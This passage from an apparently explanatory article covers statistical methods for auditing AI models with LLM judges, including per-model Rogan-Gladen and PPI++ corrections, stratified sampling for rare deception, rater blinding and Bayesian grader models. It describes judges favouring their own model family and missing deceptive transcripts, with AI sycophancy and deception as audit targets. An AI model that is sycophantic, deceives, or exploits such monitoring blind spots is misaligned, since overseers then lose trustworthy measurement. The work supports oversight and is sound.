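Auditors can also raise the correlation by making judging easier than the task, which Dorner and colleagues name as an exception to their limit. For example, the person who wrote the ice-delivery scenario can tell the judge that the plan leaves out the vans. Auditors can also keep the judge's full score instead of reducing it to a flag. When Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes-or-no verdicts with its probabilities, the saving grew for every model, though it stayed below a factor of two for the stronger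 Claude 3.5.

### A separate correction for each model

Applying one correction to a whole audit doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own family. In the earlier example with five developers, readers would flag 20% of every developer's transcripts, while the judge flags 10% of its own family's and 20% of the others'. Across all five, readers flag 20% and the judge flags 18%, so a pooled correction adds 2 points to every developer's rate. The judge's family rises to 12% and its competitors to 22%, so the false gap stays at 10 points. Separate corrections would add 10 points to the judge's family and nothing to the others.

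Correcting the judge separately for each model takes more ratings than applying one correction to all of them. At these error rates, with 40 ratings per model, the standard error of the difference between the judge's bias on its own family and on the other four is about 6 points, so an auditor could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. With 100 ratings per model, the standard error is about 4 points. If each long transcript takes an hour and a half to rate, 100 ratings for each of five models would take 750 hours.

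This cost makes it tempting to measure the judge's errors once and reuse the result. A formula from disease screening, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, seems to allow it:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / *J*, where *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In the sycophancy example, sensitivity is 50%, specificity is 97.6% and *J* is 0.48, which gives a corrected rate of 20%. If the judge makes the same errors on every model, only the judge's rate in the formula changes from model to model, so one anchor set could serve them all.

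Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
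| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate of the lead much worse, and its interval was far from the true value. Mistral's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ identified the right winner, but its interval also missed the true lead. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also had a much lower *J* on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Family preference doesn't explain this pattern, because Mistral, which is unrelated to Gemma, showed it too. Auditors therefore need separate checks even when they don't suspect favouritism.

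Fiedler recommends reporting *J* with an interval for every model, and weakening the claim if *J* is low or differs between models. But passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the difference in *J* was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind.

An auditor who changes the judge can run the new one on transcripts that people have already rated and recalculate the correction without collecting more ratings. A new subject model produces new transcripts, which may contain different faults, so PPI++ needs new human ratings at every release. Even then, small improvements are hard to confirm. If two versions of a model each get 200 ratings, with standard errors of 2.4 percentage points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.4 points, and a real fall in sycophancy from 19% to 15% could not be reliably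 distinguished from sampling error.

### Drawing the sample

The correction is valid only if the rated transcripts resemble the unrated ones, so the auditor has to draw them at random. People often read only the transcripts that the judge flagged, since those look most interesting. In the sycophancy example, they would confirm 18 of the 22 flags and lower the estimated rate from the judge's 12% to about 10%. The true rate is nearer 19%, so this would make the estimate less accurate.

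The anchor set also can't be used to improve the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are made independently of the data used for the correction. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it does well on the 200 rated transcripts, the judge will do better on those than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Refining the prompt requires a separate set of ratings, which Bloom's validation didn't have.

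Very small samples cause another problem, because the usual confidence intervals rely on approximations that need more data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the correction can do worse than human ratings alone when there are very few labels. Evalstats therefore does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. More than this minimum is better, because 15 human ratings alone have a standard error of about 10 percentage points for a fault in 18% of transcripts.

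People should rate the same unit that the audit reports. If they rate single messages but the audit reports a score per conversation, the basic method doesn't apply directly. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar mismatch in search, where people rate individual documents but the quality measure applies to a whole query.

Rare behaviour is the hardest case, because a random sample of 200 transcripts may well contain none of it, and the auditor then learns nothing about how often the judge misses it. Stratified sampling helps. The auditor divides the transcripts into groups, samples some groups more heavily, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

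Suppose the judge flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts for deception. People read all 100 and confirm 40. They also read a random 300 of the 9,900 that the judge passed, and find no deception. At the 95% confidence level, the rate of deception among the passed transcripts could still be as high as about 1%, or 99 missed cases, so the true total could be from 40 to about 140. To lower that limit to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 passed transcripts and find no deception in any of them. If they had found one case among the 300, it would have represented about 33 among the 9,900, raising the estimated total from 40 to about 73.

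Auditors can improve on this by sampling more heavily where a miss is most likely, for example among transcripts that the judge scored just below the cut-off or that another judge flagged. This works only for misses that at least one judge scored as somewhat suspicious. If every judge rates a deceptive transcript 1 out of 10, it stays in the largest group, which auditors sample at the lowest rate.

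### Rating the sample

The correction moves the judge's results towards the raters' standard. If the raters pass flattery because they enjoy it, the corrected rate will also count flattering answers as passes, so the choice of users, crowd workers or experts as raters matters as much as it does without a judge.

A stronger model is a poor substitute for human raters. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed the less confident verdicts of Jev, their fast judge, to more expensive models, accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge, even with confidence cut-offs chosen using the human labels. Correcting one judge with another would not remove the errors they share, and the narrow confidence interval would make the result look more reliable than it is.

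Researchers usually want several raters per transcript, but a fixed number of ratings estimates an average more precisely when each rating goes to a different transcript. Suppose true sycophancy scores vary between transcripts with a variance of 4 and each rating adds noise with a variance of 2. Rating 600 transcripts once each gives a standard error of √(6/600) = 0.10 points, while rating 200 transcripts three times each gives √(4.67/200) = 0.15.

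With only one rating per transcript, nobody can tell how much raters disagree or whether one is much stricter than the others. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most transcripts and three for a random subset. Raters should get transcripts at random, so that the strictest one doesn't grade most of one model's transcripts.

To check their raters, Spiliopoulou and colleagues mixed in answers they had deliberately spoiled. They removed anyone who repeatedly failed to notice these and had other raters redo that person's work. They also had a more experienced team rate a random 210 of the answers. Measured against that team's ratings, the regular raters' accuracy averaged 91%. A sycophancy audit could use a few transcripts with blatant flattery as the spoiled answers, which would catch raters who weren't reading but not raters who pasted every transcript into a chatbot.

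Raters shouldn't know which model produced the text they are rating or how the judge scored it. If seeing the judge's score pulled their ratings halfway towards it, the gap of 7 points in the example would shrink to 3.5 and the corrected rate would be 15.5% instead of 19%. This error would be hidden in the data, because the judge and the raters would seem to agree better. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* avoided the problem by recording their own ratings first.

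### Modelling judges and raters together

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without explaining why the judge was wrong. For an explanation, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, propose fitting one statistical model to all the scores, with people and model judges both treated as graders:

score = baseline + grader's general leniency + subject model's general level + extra for this grader with this subject

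The sum gives a position on a continuous hidden scale, and estimated cut-points divide that scale into the scores from 1 to 10. The distance between a 6 and a 7 can therefore differ from the distance between a 2 and a 3. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term.

Ignoring the hidden scale, simple averages show what the last term measures. These are sycophancy scores, where higher is worse:

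| | Claude's transcripts | GPT's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Claude judge | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Judge minus people | −2.5 | −1.0 |

The judge is 1 point more lenient than people on GPT's transcripts and 2.5 points more lenient on Claude's. The extra 1.5 points for Claude could come from family preference or from a tendency to favour praise that the judge and Claude share. Telling these apart requires the label swaps and paraphrases described earlier.

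Dubois and colleagues extend the model in ways that suit an anchor set. They group the graders into people and model judges, then estimate each group's average and how far each grader departs from it. The estimate for a rater who graded only a few transcripts therefore also draws on the other raters' scores. Terms for individual test items show whether graders disagree mainly on particular questions. The model can also explain poor agreement. In one illustration, Krippendorff's alpha between people and judges was below zero, but rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's general leniency. The graders had mostly disagreed about how high to score, which does little harm when an auditor only compares models.

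Treating the human ratings as scores with their own noise should also reduce the problem that noisy ratings caused in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression. However, all the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so its examples show what the method can detect, not how real judges behave. Even in the simulated test for self-bias, the ranges for a judge's own model and its rival partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data.

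*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes the narrower approach of building the judge's rates of correct flags and false alarms into the estimate. A stratified version allows the judge to perform better on some kinds of output than on others, which suits a judge that catches crude flattery but misses polite flattery.

Some auditors would rather adjust for a known bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, than collect human ratings. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make the results worse. In a collection of news summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with the human score, so adjusting for length made the best summaries harder to identify. The same could happen with warmth in a sycophancy audit. If the warmest replies were also the most sycophantic, an auditor who assumed the judge was too hard on warm replies and adjusted for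 it would hide real flattery. The auditor can use the anchor set to check whether warmth and sycophancy go together.
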